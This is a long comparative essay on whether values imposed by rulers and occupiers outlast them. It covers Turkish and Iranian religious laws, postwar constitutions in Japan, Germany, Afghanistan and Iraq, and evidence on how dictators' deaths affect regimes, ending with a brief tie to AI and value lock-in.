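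Atatürk secularised Turkey more thoroughly than either Shah secularised Iran, but no revolution followed. Religious Turks could vote against his party from 1950, and they used their votes to bring back the Arabic call to prayer. Secularisation in Iran therefore probably explains why the clergy wanted to overthrow the Shah, but dictatorship better explains why they could lead everyone else who wanted him gone. Liberals, communists and many unveiled women marched with the clergy, and some of those women put on a chador in protest without expecting to have to keep wearing it.

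### Compulsory veiling

Within weeks of the 1979 revolution, Khomeini's office suspended the 1967 family law. In March, less than a month after the old regime fell, Khomeini announced that women should not work in government offices with their hair uncovered. Thousands of women demonstrated in Tehran for several days, and the government backed down. It brought the rule back for public offices in 1980, when Khomeini was stronger, and a 1983 law allowed up to 74 lashes for any woman who appeared in public without a hijab.

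The government then taught its version of Islam in every school for more than forty years. It is hard to find out what people came to believe, because courts can treat leaving Islam as a capital offence. In the official census, more than 99 per cent of the population is Muslim, and nearly everyone identifies as Muslim in face-to-face surveys.

An online survey produced very different results. The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation in the Netherlands, received about 50,000 anonymous responses in June 2020, roughly nine in ten of them from people in Iran. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents believed in God, but only 32 per cent called themselves Shia Muslims, although Shia Islam is the official religion. About 9 per cent said they were atheists. Nearly half said they had stopped being religious, and more than 70 per cent opposed compulsory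 hijab.

Critics object that this was not a random sample. GAMAAN spread the questionnaire through social media and asked respondents to pass it on, so people without internet access or with no interest in the subject were less likely to take part. GAMAAN weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, education and region, but this cannot correct the results if, say, disaffected graduates were more likely to answer than devout ones. About 8 per cent of respondents called themselves Zoroastrians, followers of Iran's main religion before Islam, which would mean several million people, but the 2011 census counted only about 25,000. Most of these respondents were probably expressing dislike of the Islamic Republic or pride in ancient Persia, and the same could be true of some who declined to call themselves Muslim.

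The survey is therefore poor evidence for exact percentages, but the government's own polling points in the same direction. In a face-to-face survey for the culture ministry, which reached the press in early 2024, about 73 per cent of respondents favoured separating religion from the state, up from about 31 per cent in 2015. Any respondents who feared the government had reason to give the opposite answer. Belief in God appears to remain widespread, but support for religious government seems to have fallen a great deal.

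### Who rules Iran, and who enforces the dress law

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died after Iran's morality police arrested her over her hijab. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed more than 500 people, according to human rights groups. Many women then stopped covering their hair. Parliament passed a stricter hijab law with heavy fines, but in December 2024 the Supreme National Security Council stopped it from taking effect because it feared more unrest.

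Israel and the United States killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, in an air strike on 28 February 2026. A week later the Islamic Republic named his son Mojtaba to succeed him. In July Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that Mojtaba had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. In August Perry (2026) cited in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* Israeli officials who believed that Mojtaba was badly wounded, and former intelligence officers who thought the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's military force, might now dominate.

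The regime has nevertheless survived, and its declared ideology has changed little. Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP profile from June, found that the dozen or so written messages issued in his name repeated his father's confrontational line. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026* (2026), a historian's blog post from the first week of the war, offers a reason. A ruler's death can end a regime that depends on personal ties to him, but where power belongs to offices, killing the officeholders causes only brief confusion because the institutions choose replacements by their own rules. Hereditary succession does not fit neatly with rule by institutions, but a state that can function for months without anyone seeing its leader does not depend much on him personally.

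The dress law has fared worse than the regime. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that the patrols have largely vanished and that uncovered hair is now common, though the law remains and the change is uneven. Hardliners want the patrols back. The head of the judiciary, Gholam-Hossein Mohseni Ejei, has complained of "nudity" in the streets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*. Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026) describes how the argument over enforcement revived during the war. In mid-September, AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026) reported that the authorities were still reluctant to act while they dealt with a war and a failing economy. They might enforce the law again if those pressures eased, so it is too early to call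 this a reversal.

### Why the Turkish code lasted and Iranian unveiling did not

Atatürk's reforms lasted longer than Reza Shah's ban on the veil partly because they still had powerful defenders after he died. His party ruled for another twelve years, and the army and courts protected his laws for decades after that. A generation grew up under the civil code before anyone hostile to it could win an election. Reza Shah had an army and a bureaucracy but no party, and an invasion removed him five and a half years after the ban.

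The kind of rule also mattered. Couples needed the state to recognise their marriage to inherit from each other or register their children without difficulty, so the code gave them a reason to come to the authorities. They could hold a religious wedding as well or instead. Many villagers did without the civil ceremony for decades, and parliament repeatedly passed laws to legitimise their children. The state could tolerate this without giving up the code. A ban on veils, by contrast, required policemen to confront women in the street every day over what many of them considered a matter of modesty and family honour.

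Comparing rules within each country supports this second explanation. Turkey's hat law had the same defenders as the civil code, but it stopped being enforced. Iran also adopted a civil code under Reza Shah, between 1928 and 1935, and much of it is still in force after an invasion and a revolution. Compulsory veiling in Iran has lasted far longer than compulsory unveiling did and has had a committed government behind it, but many women still uncovered their hair once the patrols withdrew.

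But Iran's civil code had kept most of the Islamic rules on marriage and inheritance, so the clergy had little reason to abolish it in 1979. The family law of 1967 did restrict those rules, and Khomeini's office suspended it almost immediately, although it was also enforced through courts and registry offices. A law enforced this way takes little effort to maintain, which helps it survive a government's indifference, as the Turkish code did under the Democrats. That ease of enforcement offers little protection against a new ruler determined to get rid of the law, and Turkey has not yet had a ruler determined to abolish its civil code.

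## Constitutions written by occupiers

The occupiers of Japan and western Germany after 1945, of Afghanistan after 2001 and of Iraq after 2003 all wanted new constitutions. The British and Soviet armies that removed Reza Shah in 1941, by contrast, left Iran's constitution in place. An occupier usually plans to leave, so its constitution has to survive without its army's support. Japan's took effect in 1947 and nobody has amended it, while Afghanistan's collapsed in August 2021, two weeks before the last American troops left.

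### Drafting Japan's constitution

General Douglas MacArthur, who governed Japan for the Allies after its surrender, at first left constitutional reform to the Japanese. The cabinet gave the work to Joji Matsumoto, a professor of commercial law, who saw little need to change the constitution of 1889. On 1 February 1946 the newspaper Mainichi published a draft from his Constitutional Investigation Committee (1946). The draft began by declaring Japan a monarchy and left sovereignty with the emperor.

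The leak caused an outcry, and MacArthur used it to take over the drafting. He gave his staff a short list of requirements: the people would be sovereign, the emperor would stay as head of state, and Japan would give up war and abolish its nobility. Records at the National Diet Library show that the staff met on 4 February, divided the work among committees, and combined the committees' drafts into 92 articles. They finished on 12 February and gave the text to the Japanese government the next day. On 22 February the government decided, in effect, to accept it.

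MacArthur was in a hurry because a commission of Allied governments claimed authority over any new constitution, and some of those governments wanted to punish the emperor for the war. Japanese officials wanted to protect the emperor, so they had a strong reason to cooperate. MacArthur and the officials presented the draft as Japanese, and the occupation's censors stopped newspapers from reporting who had written it.

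Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2008), in *Constitution Making in Occupied States*, call the making of Japan's postwar constitution "collusion more than imposition". Japanese officials won a parliament with two chambers instead of one and removed an article that would have made the state the ultimate owner of all land. When translating the draft, the cabinet minister Matsumoto Jōji limited many rights to Japanese nationals. He also dropped the preamble, but the Americans put it back. The new constitution was in everyday Japanese, unlike the old one, whose archaic language few people could follow. During the parliamentary debates in the summer of 1946, Socialists added a right to a minimum standard of living.

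"Collusion" understates the pressure on the Japanese officials, though. Whitney, the general in charge of the drafting, rejected Matsumoto's version outright and made his own staff's text the basis for all later drafts. The officials could negotiate over land ownership and the number of legislative chambers, but not over who was sovereign.

The origin of Article 9, in which Japan renounces war and promises never to maintain armed forces, is less clear. MacArthur later said that the prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara, had suggested it, and Shidehara also claimed the idea. Neither man was a neutral witness, because the US government had long wanted Japan to rearm by the time MacArthur published his memoirs in 1964, and Shidehara had helped maintain the fiction that the Japanese had written the whole constitution.

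### Why nobody has amended it

An amendment to Japan's constitution needs two-thirds of each house of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the time since 1955, has always wanted to revise the constitution. During the Cold War the Socialists usually held enough seats to prevent it.

*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, an earlier draft of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's paper, explains the result as a bargain. The left valued Article 9 as protection against a return to militarism, and the right valued the emperor's survival. Each side disliked part of the document but had more to lose than to gain from reopening it. The LDP was also divided, because its more pragmatic leaders preferred economic growth to a fight over the army.

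The bargain came under strain in 1960. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, who wanted to revise the constitution, pushed a new security treaty with the United States through parliament while the opposition was absent. Huge crowds protested, and Kishi resigned. The treaty survived, but Kishi's successor focused on the economy and left the constitution alone.

In 2008 Elkins and colleagues thought this arrangement had broken down, because the Socialists had almost disappeared, and expected an amendment within a few years. None came, even though parties favouring revision held two-thirds of both houses for a time after 2016. The parties disagreed over the wording and could not count on winning a referendum.

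The text of Article 9 has lasted better than the policy it originally described, because Japanese governments changed the policy without amending the text. In 1954 Japan created the Self-Defense Forces, which are an army, navy and air force in all but name. Ministers justified them partly by a phrase that parliament had inserted into the article in 1946. In 2014 the government reinterpreted the article again to allow Japan to help defend an ally under attack in some circumstances.

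The LDP won two-thirds of the lower house on its own in February 2026, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants an amendment proposal in sight by the party's convention in February 2027. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) explains why that will be hard. The governing coalition has no majority in the upper house, and its two parties disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep the article and add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, while its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the ban on armed forces.

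Voters are another obstacle. Sakaiya's *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (2026) observes that they broadly support a stronger defence but do not share the ruling party's wish to amend Article 9. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026) reports that about 14,000 people rallied against revision in Tokyo on 3 November. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and China has its own reasons to oppose Japanese rearmament, but revision does face opposition in Japan's parliament.

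American enforcement cannot explain why Article 9 of Japan's constitution lasted. The United States began pressing Japan to rearm around 1950, and in 1953 Vice-President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo that the clause had been a mistake. Many Japanese continued to defend it.

### West Germany's incomplete purge

The Allies also tried to remove Nazis from German public life. In the American zone every adult had to fill in a questionnaire about their past, and from 1946 German tribunals judged the answers. The tribunals in the three western zones decided about 3.7 million cases. They put fewer than 25,000 people in the two most serious categories and classed about a million as mere followers. Neighbours and priests supplied certificates of good character, and the Americans lost interest as the Cold War began. A 1951 law let most dismissed officials return to work. In 1957 about three-quarters of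 the senior officials in the federal justice ministry were former Nazi party members.

The leniency was less just, but it may have helped democracy. *Regime Change*, an article that draws lessons from West Germany for Iraq, argues that strong institutions and moral ambiguity about the Nazi past helped build popular support for the new state. Former party members could make careers in the republic, so they had less reason to work against it. The article also argues that these circumstances probably can't be repeated.

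Germans had much more control over their constitution than the Japanese did. In July 1948 the American, British and French military governors told the heads of the western states to call an assembly and set conditions for the constitution, such as a federal system and protection of individual rights. The state parliaments chose 65 delegates, who worked in Bonn from September under Konrad Adenauer. The governors objected several times that the draft gave the central government too much power, especially over taxes. The delegates conceded some points and refused others. They adopted the text in May 1949 and called it a Basic Law because they did not want a permanent constitution for only half the country.

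The delegates were mainly trying to avoid the failures of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that had governed Germany from 1919 to 1933. Under the constitution they wrote, parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a new one, and the constitutional court can ban parties that seek to destroy democracy. Article 79 forbids any amendment abolishing the principles of human dignity, democracy or federalism.

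Parliament has amended the rest of the Basic Law more than sixty times. It added provisions for armed forces in 1956 and emergency powers in 1968, adapted the text to reunification in 1990, and relaxed the limits on borrowing for defence in 2025. Frequent amendment has probably helped the Basic Law last, because a government that needs a change can get one without attacking the whole system.

Public support came later than the institutions. In American surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 per cent of Germans in the American zone said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out, and in August 1947 55 per cent said so. When the Allensbach Institute asked West Germans in 1951 when Germany had been best off in that century, about 45 per cent chose the years before 1914, about 42 per cent the peacetime years under Hitler, and only 2 per cent the present. By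 1963 more than 60 per cent chose the present. That question measures prosperity as much as politics, but support for having several parties, a more direct measure of political views, also rose from about half of West Germans in 1950 to about three-quarters in the mid-1950s.

As late as 1959, when an international survey asked people what they were proud of in their country, only 7 per cent of West Germans mentioned their political institutions, compared with 85 per cent of Americans. By then the Basic Law had been in force for ten years, through some of the fastest economic growth in German history. Some older beliefs, such as the anti-Semitism of Germans schooled under the Nazis, lasted much longer.

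### Afghanistan in 1929 and 2021

Reforms from Kabul met opposition decades before the American occupation. King Amanullah, who won full independence from Britain in 1919, gave Afghanistan its first constitution in 1923. He opened schools for girls and tried to restrict child marriage and polygamy. A revolt in 1924 forced him to withdraw some of these reforms. After touring Europe, Turkey and Iran in 1927 and 1928, he went further, ordering European dress in parts of Kabul and sending a group of girls to study in Turkey. His wife, Queen Soraya, appeared in public without a veil.

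Tribes in the east rebelled in November 1928. Amanullah had neglected his army, and much of it would not fight for him. In January 1929 he cancelled most of his reforms and abdicated. Habibullah Kalakani, the rebel leader who took Kabul, closed the girls' schools. He lost power that October, but the new king, Nadir Shah, was careful not to offend the clergy. Girls' schooling returned slowly under his family, and the constitution of 1964 gave women the vote.

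After the United States and its Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban in 2001, an Afghan commission wrote a new constitution with help from foreign advisers. An assembly of about 500 delegates approved it in January 2004. The constitution made Afghanistan an Islamic republic with an elected president, gave men and women equal rights, and reserved about a quarter of the seats in the lower house for women. Millions of girls went to school, mostly in the cities and safer provinces.

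The Taliban had never surrendered, and they fought the new government from the countryside and from Pakistan. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with them to withdraw its forces. As the troops left in the summer of 2021, the Afghan army collapsed. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August and have ruled by decree since.

The Taliban kept girls out of secondary school from September 2021, promised to readmit them in March 2022, and changed their minds on the day the schools opened. They barred women from universities that December and from medical training two years later. When the school year began in March 2025, the ban on schooling after the sixth grade was keeping about 2.2 million girls out of school.

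Support for girls' education seems to have survived better than the law. In a door-to-door survey that UN Women published in 2025, about nine in ten Afghans said it was important for girls to continue their education, and rural men were only slightly less likely to agree. People may have told interviewers from an international organisation what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. Even so, the Taliban's ban now appears unpopular with most of the people they govern, whereas in 1929 a rebel could win support by opposing girls' schools. The occupation was only partly responsible for this change, since Afghan governments had been expanding girls' education for decades before the wars.

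### How much of Iraq's constitution operates

Iraqi politicians, most of them Shia or Kurdish, wrote Iraq's constitution in 2005 under heavy American pressure to meet a deadline. Nearly 80 per cent of voters approved it in the October referendum, but most Sunni Arabs opposed it. In two provinces more than two-thirds of voters rejected it, and the same result in a third province would have defeated it.

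Many of the main institutions set out in Iraq's constitution function. Iraqis have voted in six parliamentary elections under it, most recently in November 2025, and power has passed between prime ministers without a coup. The Kurdistan Region has its own parliament and security forces, as the constitution provides.

Other parts have not been put into practice. Parliament has never set up the second chamber that the constitution requires. The government never held the referendum on the disputed city of Kirkuk that was due by the end of 2007. The Federal Supreme Court still works under a law older than the constitution, because parliament has not passed the one meant to replace it. The constitution forbids militias outside the armed forces, but several powerful ones remain, some with seats in parliament. The most important rule of Iraqi politics is a custom outside the text, under which the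 prime minister is a Shia, the president a Kurd and the speaker of parliament a Sunni.

The drafters also left the division of oil revenue to a later law. Elkins and colleagues argued at the time that this gave Sunnis little reason to support the arrangement, because the Shia parties were sure to win the election that would decide who wrote that law. Twenty years later, parliament had still not passed a comprehensive oil law.

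### How long such constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues counted 107 occupations of independent states since 1816. Only 26 of them produced new constitutions, 42 in total, counting those adopted up to three years after the occupiers left. The life expectancy of an occupation constitution is about thirteen years, compared with about seventeen for all national constitutions. They write that half of the few that outlive the occupation are replaced within two years.

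The table in their draft is less bleak. It shows how long 26 constitutions lasted after the occupation. The median was seven years, and only eight had lasted two years or less. One of those eight was Iraq's, which was new at the time and is still in force.

The list also includes some odd cases. It treats France's 1946 constitution as a product of the German occupation and Mexico's 1867 constitution as a product of the French one, although the Mexicans had just driven out the French and shot the emperor France had installed. It also omits West Germany's Basic Law. The averages are therefore only a rough guide to what happens when an occupier shapes the text.

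Lifespan is also a poor measure of success. Afghanistan's constitution lasted seventeen years, the average for all constitutions, but foreign troops defended it the whole time. Iraq's has already lasted longer than the average, though much of it is not enforced.

Elkins and colleagues offer a good reason to expect occupation constitutions to be fragile. No outside authority enforces an ordinary constitution, so it lasts only if the losers in politics would rather keep it than risk negotiating a new one. Citizens also have to be ready to act together when a government breaks the rules, which few will do unless they expect others to join them. While a foreign army enforces the constitution, nobody in the country has to learn to enforce it themselves. In Cuba's 1902 constitution, the United States reserved a right to intervene, and Cuban factions then refused to compromise because each hoped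 to bring the Americans in on its own side.

### Whether imposed regime change leads to democracy

Downes and Monten (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state forcibly removed another's leader. On average, the targets became little more democratic than similar states that had kept their leaders. Sponsoring elections or building other democratic institutions worked only in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government.

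Comparing similar states matters because interveners may choose unusually difficult countries, which would make intervention look worse than it is. Peceny (2014) points out in *Article Review 26* that efforts to build institutions had a clear positive effect in the full data (6,618 observations), but a weak and uncertain one once Downes and Monten compared only similar countries. He accepts that the second result deserves more weight, but objects that they left out interventions that did not remove a leader, such as the settlement of the Bosnian war. He argues that adding some of these might have strengthened the case for institution-building. Adding failed attempts to overthrow governments would have weakened it.

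In *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a policy brief on the same research, Downes and Monten report that democracies had no more success than dictatorships when they intervened. They exclude countries such as France and the Netherlands, where the Allies restored a democracy that Germany had interrupted. In a 2011 essay reposted by Artepolitica, Downes wrote that more than 40 per cent of countries have a civil war within ten years of an imposed regime change.

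### Why two lasted and two struggled

| | Japan | West Germany | Afghanistan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier elected government | Party cabinets in the 1920s | Weimar Republic | Parliament, 1964–73 | Weak parliament before 1958 |
| Economy before the war | Industrial | Industrial | Very poor | Dependent on oil |
| State when occupation began | Mostly intact | No central government, but working local offices | Mostly destroyed | Army and ruling party dissolved by the occupiers |
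| Defeat | Total | Total | Taliban regrouped | Insurgency within months |
| American protection | Continues | Continues | Ended in 2021 | Troops left in 2011, returned in 2014 |
| Authors | Americans, with Japanese changes | Germans, under Allied conditions | Afghans, with foreign advisers | Iraqis, under American pressure |

Most of these conditions favour the same two countries, so four cases cannot separate them. A few other cases help.

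Downes and Monten's larger sample suggests that prior democratic experience and wealth help democracy take hold, but they were not enough to save the Weimar Republic. Germany in 1919 was industrial, had held national elections for half a century, and wrote its own constitution, but its democracy lasted only fourteen years.

Total defeat is a clearer difference between Weimar and Bonn. In 1918 the Allies left most of Germany unoccupied, and the generals could claim that civilians had betrayed an unbeaten army. Nobody could claim this in 1945. Elkins and colleagues suggest that defeat also left the Japanese with an ideological vacuum that democratic ideas could fill, whereas Iraqis already had strong religious loyalties when Saddam Hussein fell. The German surveys count against the idea that total defeat generally creates such a vacuum, since more than half of the Germans surveyed in 1947 still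 had some sympathy for Nazism. Defeat had ended any hope of bringing Nazism back, but it had not made everyone stop believing in it.

The loss of state capacity probably explains much of what went wrong in Iraq. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the army and dismissed senior members of the ruling Baath party, and many of the Sunni soldiers who lost their jobs joined the insurgency. MacArthur, by contrast, governed Japan through its existing ministries, and West Germany soon rehired its dismissed officials. *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* (2010) found that imposed regime changes led to civil war almost only where there had been a war between states and the intervener changed the institutions as well as the leader. Japan and West Germany met both conditions and stayed peaceful, so the conditions raise the risk of civil war but don't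 make it certain. Leaving the institutions in place may lower that risk, but Downes and Monten found that replacing only the leader seldom produces democracy.

Afghanistan is the clearest evidence that an imposed constitution can depend on a security guarantee, since its constitution fell as soon as the guarantee ended. *An Occupation with Democratization* (Mathewson 2013) explains the survival of imposed democracies by outside threats and by relations between the occupier and the new government. Fear of the Soviet Union gave conservatives in Japan and West Germany a reason to accept American terms. But South Korea had a similar threat and a similar guarantee, and it was under authoritarian rule for most of the period until 1987. American forces have never left Japan or Germany, so neither constitution has been tested without them, though after seventy years of elections it seems unlikely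 that either depends on them.

Local authorship has the least support as an explanation for why these constitutions last. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 yes-or-no questions about rights. Of 63 constitutions in force by 1946, the American one was the sixth most similar to Japan's new constitution, and the most similar was Japan's own of 1889. Of 191 in force in 2005, the American one ranked 176th in similarity to Iraq's. The occupier's influence was therefore much easier to see in Japan's constitution, which lasted without trouble, than in Iraq's. The measure covers only rights and cannot show whether people felt the document was theirs. But local authorship was not enough in Afghanistan, where the constitution of King Amanullah, who had just won the country's independence, did not save his reforms.

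## Conditions that decided the outcomes

The four occupations differ in too many ways for a comparison among them to isolate the effect of any one condition, but the earlier cases combine the conditions differently. In the table, "a generation later" means roughly 25 to 30 years after enforcement stopped or, where the rule continued, after its founder left power. The table omits the American ban on German because no single ruler imposed it.

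| Case | Years enforced | Reach | Successor | Control of schools | Prior support | What ended it | A generation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary I's Catholicism | 5 | Every parish | Hostile | Partial | Probably strong | Her death | Small Catholic minority |
| Elizabeth I's Protestantism | 44, then continued | Every parish | Friendly | Partial | Divided | Outlasted her | Protestant majority |
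| German princes' churches | About 250 | Whole territories | Free to change until 1648 | Mostly through churches | Varied | End of the Empire, 1806 | Map almost unchanged |
| Spanish Inquisition | About 350 | National, few judges | Friendly | Mostly through the Church | Strong among old Catholic families | Crown abolished it | Catholic country |
| Japan's ban on Christianity | 259 | Every household | Friendly | Little | Strong outside Christian areas | Foreign pressure | Very few Christians |
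| Soviet atheism | About 70 | National, uneven | Friendly until Gorbachev | Full | Weak | Gorbachev's reforms | Orthodox identity, little churchgoing |
| East German atheism | About 40 | National | Friendly until 1989 | Full | Weak | Revolution | Most people without religion |
| Nazi anti-Semitism | 12 | National | Hostile | Almost full | Varied by town | Military defeat | Strongest among those schooled then |
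| Chinese collective farms | About 25 | Almost every village | Hostile | Full | Weak | Party's decision | Family farms on collective land |
| China's one-child rule | 35 | National, looser in villages | Friendly, later hostile | Full | Weak in villages | Party's decision | Too early; births still falling |
| Turkish civil code | Since 1926 | Weak in villages at first | Friendly | Full | Educated elite | Still in force | In force |
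| Turkish-language call to prayer | 18 | National | Friendly, then hostile | Full | Weak | Election | Arabic call restored |
| Iranian unveiling | Under 6 | Mostly towns | Indifferent | Few children in school | Small urban elite | Invasion | Voluntary in the urban middle class |
| Iranian compulsory veil | Since 1983 | National, now lax | Friendly | Full | Divided | Still law | Still enforced, though lax since |
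| Japan's constitution | 5 under occupation | National | Wanted changes | Reformed by occupiers | Some | Still in force | Unamended |
| West Germany's Basic Law | 6 under occupation | National | Friendly | German states | Low at first | Still in force | Widely supported |
| Afghanistan's constitution | 17 | Cities, safer provinces | Hostile | Partial | Divided | Taliban victory | Too early |
| Iraq's constitution | Since 2005 | Partial | Mostly friendly | Partial | Sunnis opposed | Still in force | Too early |

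The official policy ended whenever a hostile successor took power, which is nearly true by definition. It is harder to explain why some rulers had successors who kept their policies, and why some populations kept the values after the policy ended.

### Enforcement

Enforcement changed what people did in public. Tudor parishes altered their services when ordered to, and East German families gave up confirmation within a few years of serious pressure. People often changed their conduct again when the pressure eased, as they did with Turkey's hat law and Iran's rules on the veil.

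How well a state enforced a rule was a poor predictor of what remained afterwards. Turkish mosques gave the call to prayer in Turkish for eighteen years, then returned to Arabic almost as soon as the law allowed it. In two other cases, people had their own reasons to continue, and did so even after the government that had imposed the rule wanted the opposite. Japan has kept Article 9 of its constitution, although the Americans soon wanted the country to rearm, and Chinese couples still have small families, although their government now pays them to have more children.

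Bryan Caplan argued in a post on Econlib (2010) that extreme brutality keeps a regime stable. He wrote that the Soviet Union was most stable when its elite behaved worst, and that Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have killed a few million people and stayed in power. The Khmer Rouge are a problem for this view. They killed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's population and lasted less than four years, partly because their border raids provoked Vietnam into invading. Monks were taking vows again before the end of 1979, the year the regime fell.

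Caplan (2008) argues in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that most of it served to change how people behaved. If so, a successor who mainly wants to keep power can stop trying to remake people with little risk to his rule. Khrushchev ended the mass terror, although he kept up the attack on religion, and Deng ended the communes. Their parties governed for decades afterwards.

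### Does a new ruler bring new values?

Caplan claims that succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. As evidence, he points out in extracts from his chapter posted on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan's view is that totalitarian regimes have ended either through foreign defeat or because new leaders made them less totalitarian.

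Part of his explanation is that revolutions select for fanatics. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, he writes that the prospects of a revolutionary dictatorship are bleak until its whole founding generation has died. China fits this badly, because Deng, who had joined the party in the 1920s, dismantled the communes with the support of other veterans. Mao's death mattered because it removed his veto, even though most of his generation was still in charge.

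The party may not have chosen Deng for his policies either. Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) discusses Joseph Torigian's book on the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. Torigian argues that personal prestige, old grudges and control of armed force mattered more than policy disagreements in deciding who won. If he is right, the new ruler's values were partly a matter of luck.

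*AGI and Lock-in* cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. This suggests that death matters less than Caplan thinks. Sandberg fitted a statistical model to a database of political leaders to see how age affects the risk of losing office. Dictators ruled for about twelve years on average, so four more would be an increase of a third. A dictator's risk of losing power starts high, falls as he gets rid of his rivals, and later rises slowly, partly because he ages. Few dictators last long enough for that rise to matter.

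Other counts also indicate that most dictators are in more danger from colleagues than from old age. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. That total excludes rulers who died naturally or left by constitutional means, so it overstates the share of all departures caused by coups.

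An average over all dictators is not very informative about lasting values, because a ruler who falls after two years has seldom had time to impose any. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, death in office was the most common way to leave, at 31 per cent. Protests removed 24 per cent and coups 10 per cent. The figure for death in office was 40 per cent for personalist rulers, who share little power with a party or an army, and 50 per cent for those aged 65 or over.

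Ageing may also matter more than it used to. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. Sandberg's figure of four years could therefore be about right for the typical past dictator but too low for the rulers most likely to entrench their values.

### What happens after a dictator dies

Most autocratic regimes survive the death of their leader. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016) covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place the next year in 87 per cent of cases, and five years later in 76 per cent. After other kinds of departure, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor suggest that a dictator who dies in office leaves behind colleagues who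 chose to support him and would risk their own privileges by fighting one another. Regimes without a strong party or army collapsed in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent of the more institutionalised ones.

Assassination seems to be more disruptive than a natural death. *Do Assassinations Change History?* (NBER, 2008) compares successful and failed attempts on autocrats' lives. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year if the attempt succeeded. Since luck often decides whether an assassin succeeds, this is fairly good evidence that removing the ruler caused the difference. However, countries where somebody tries to kill the ruler are probably less stable than those where he dies naturally.

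The figures on natural deaths measure who governs, not what the government believes, so they do not refute Caplan. Five years after Stalin and Mao died, their parties were still in charge but had changed their policies a great deal. A related mistake is to treat every change of leader as a change of regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) warn in *Autocratic Breakdown* that researchers who do this underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent. Nobody seems to have built a similar dataset on whether rulers' values survived their deaths.

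Studies of economic growth offer indirect evidence. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The state of the economy does not determine when such deaths happen, so they can help show what difference a leader makes. The paper compared growth in the five years before and after each death, and tested whether the changes were larger than those in the same countries at other times.

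The variance of these changes in growth, a measure of how widely they differ, was 31 per cent higher around a leader's death than normal. It was 62 per cent higher for autocrats, while there was no detectable effect for democratic leaders. Jones and Olken calculate that replacing an autocrat with one who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. But growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost zero.

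One of their results is a problem for Caplan's argument, because autocrats had a strong effect on growth in countries without political parties and no effect in countries with them. China is one of their most dramatic examples, with growth of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards, but it seems to have been unusual for a party state. Growth is only a rough guide to values, since a new ruler could keep the economic policy and change the religious one. The method also cannot distinguish a leader who made no difference from one whose successor was very similar.

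### The arithmetic of repeated successions

Suppose each succession preserves a ruler's values with probability 0.9. The values then survive ten successions with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and forty with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. The Soviet Union had eight leaders in 69 years. At that pace, forty successions would take three to four centuries.

Lasting a million years would be far harder. With a new ruler every 25 years, there would be 40,000 successions, and to have even odds of surviving them all, the chance of failure at each would have to be about one in 58,000. No known system of succession is nearly that reliable, which is why the possibility that AI could remove succession matters so much to the lock-in argument.

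The calculation unrealistically assumes that every succession has the same odds and that one outcome does not affect the next. Regimes differ in how well they handle succession. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021) lists ancient Greek tyrannies, including ten in Corinth, Syracuse, Samos, Miletus and Pherae, where power depended on one man or his family. Five of these ten ended with their first ruler, and none lasted more than three generations. Japan's ban on Christianity, by contrast, survived thirteen handovers between shoguns.

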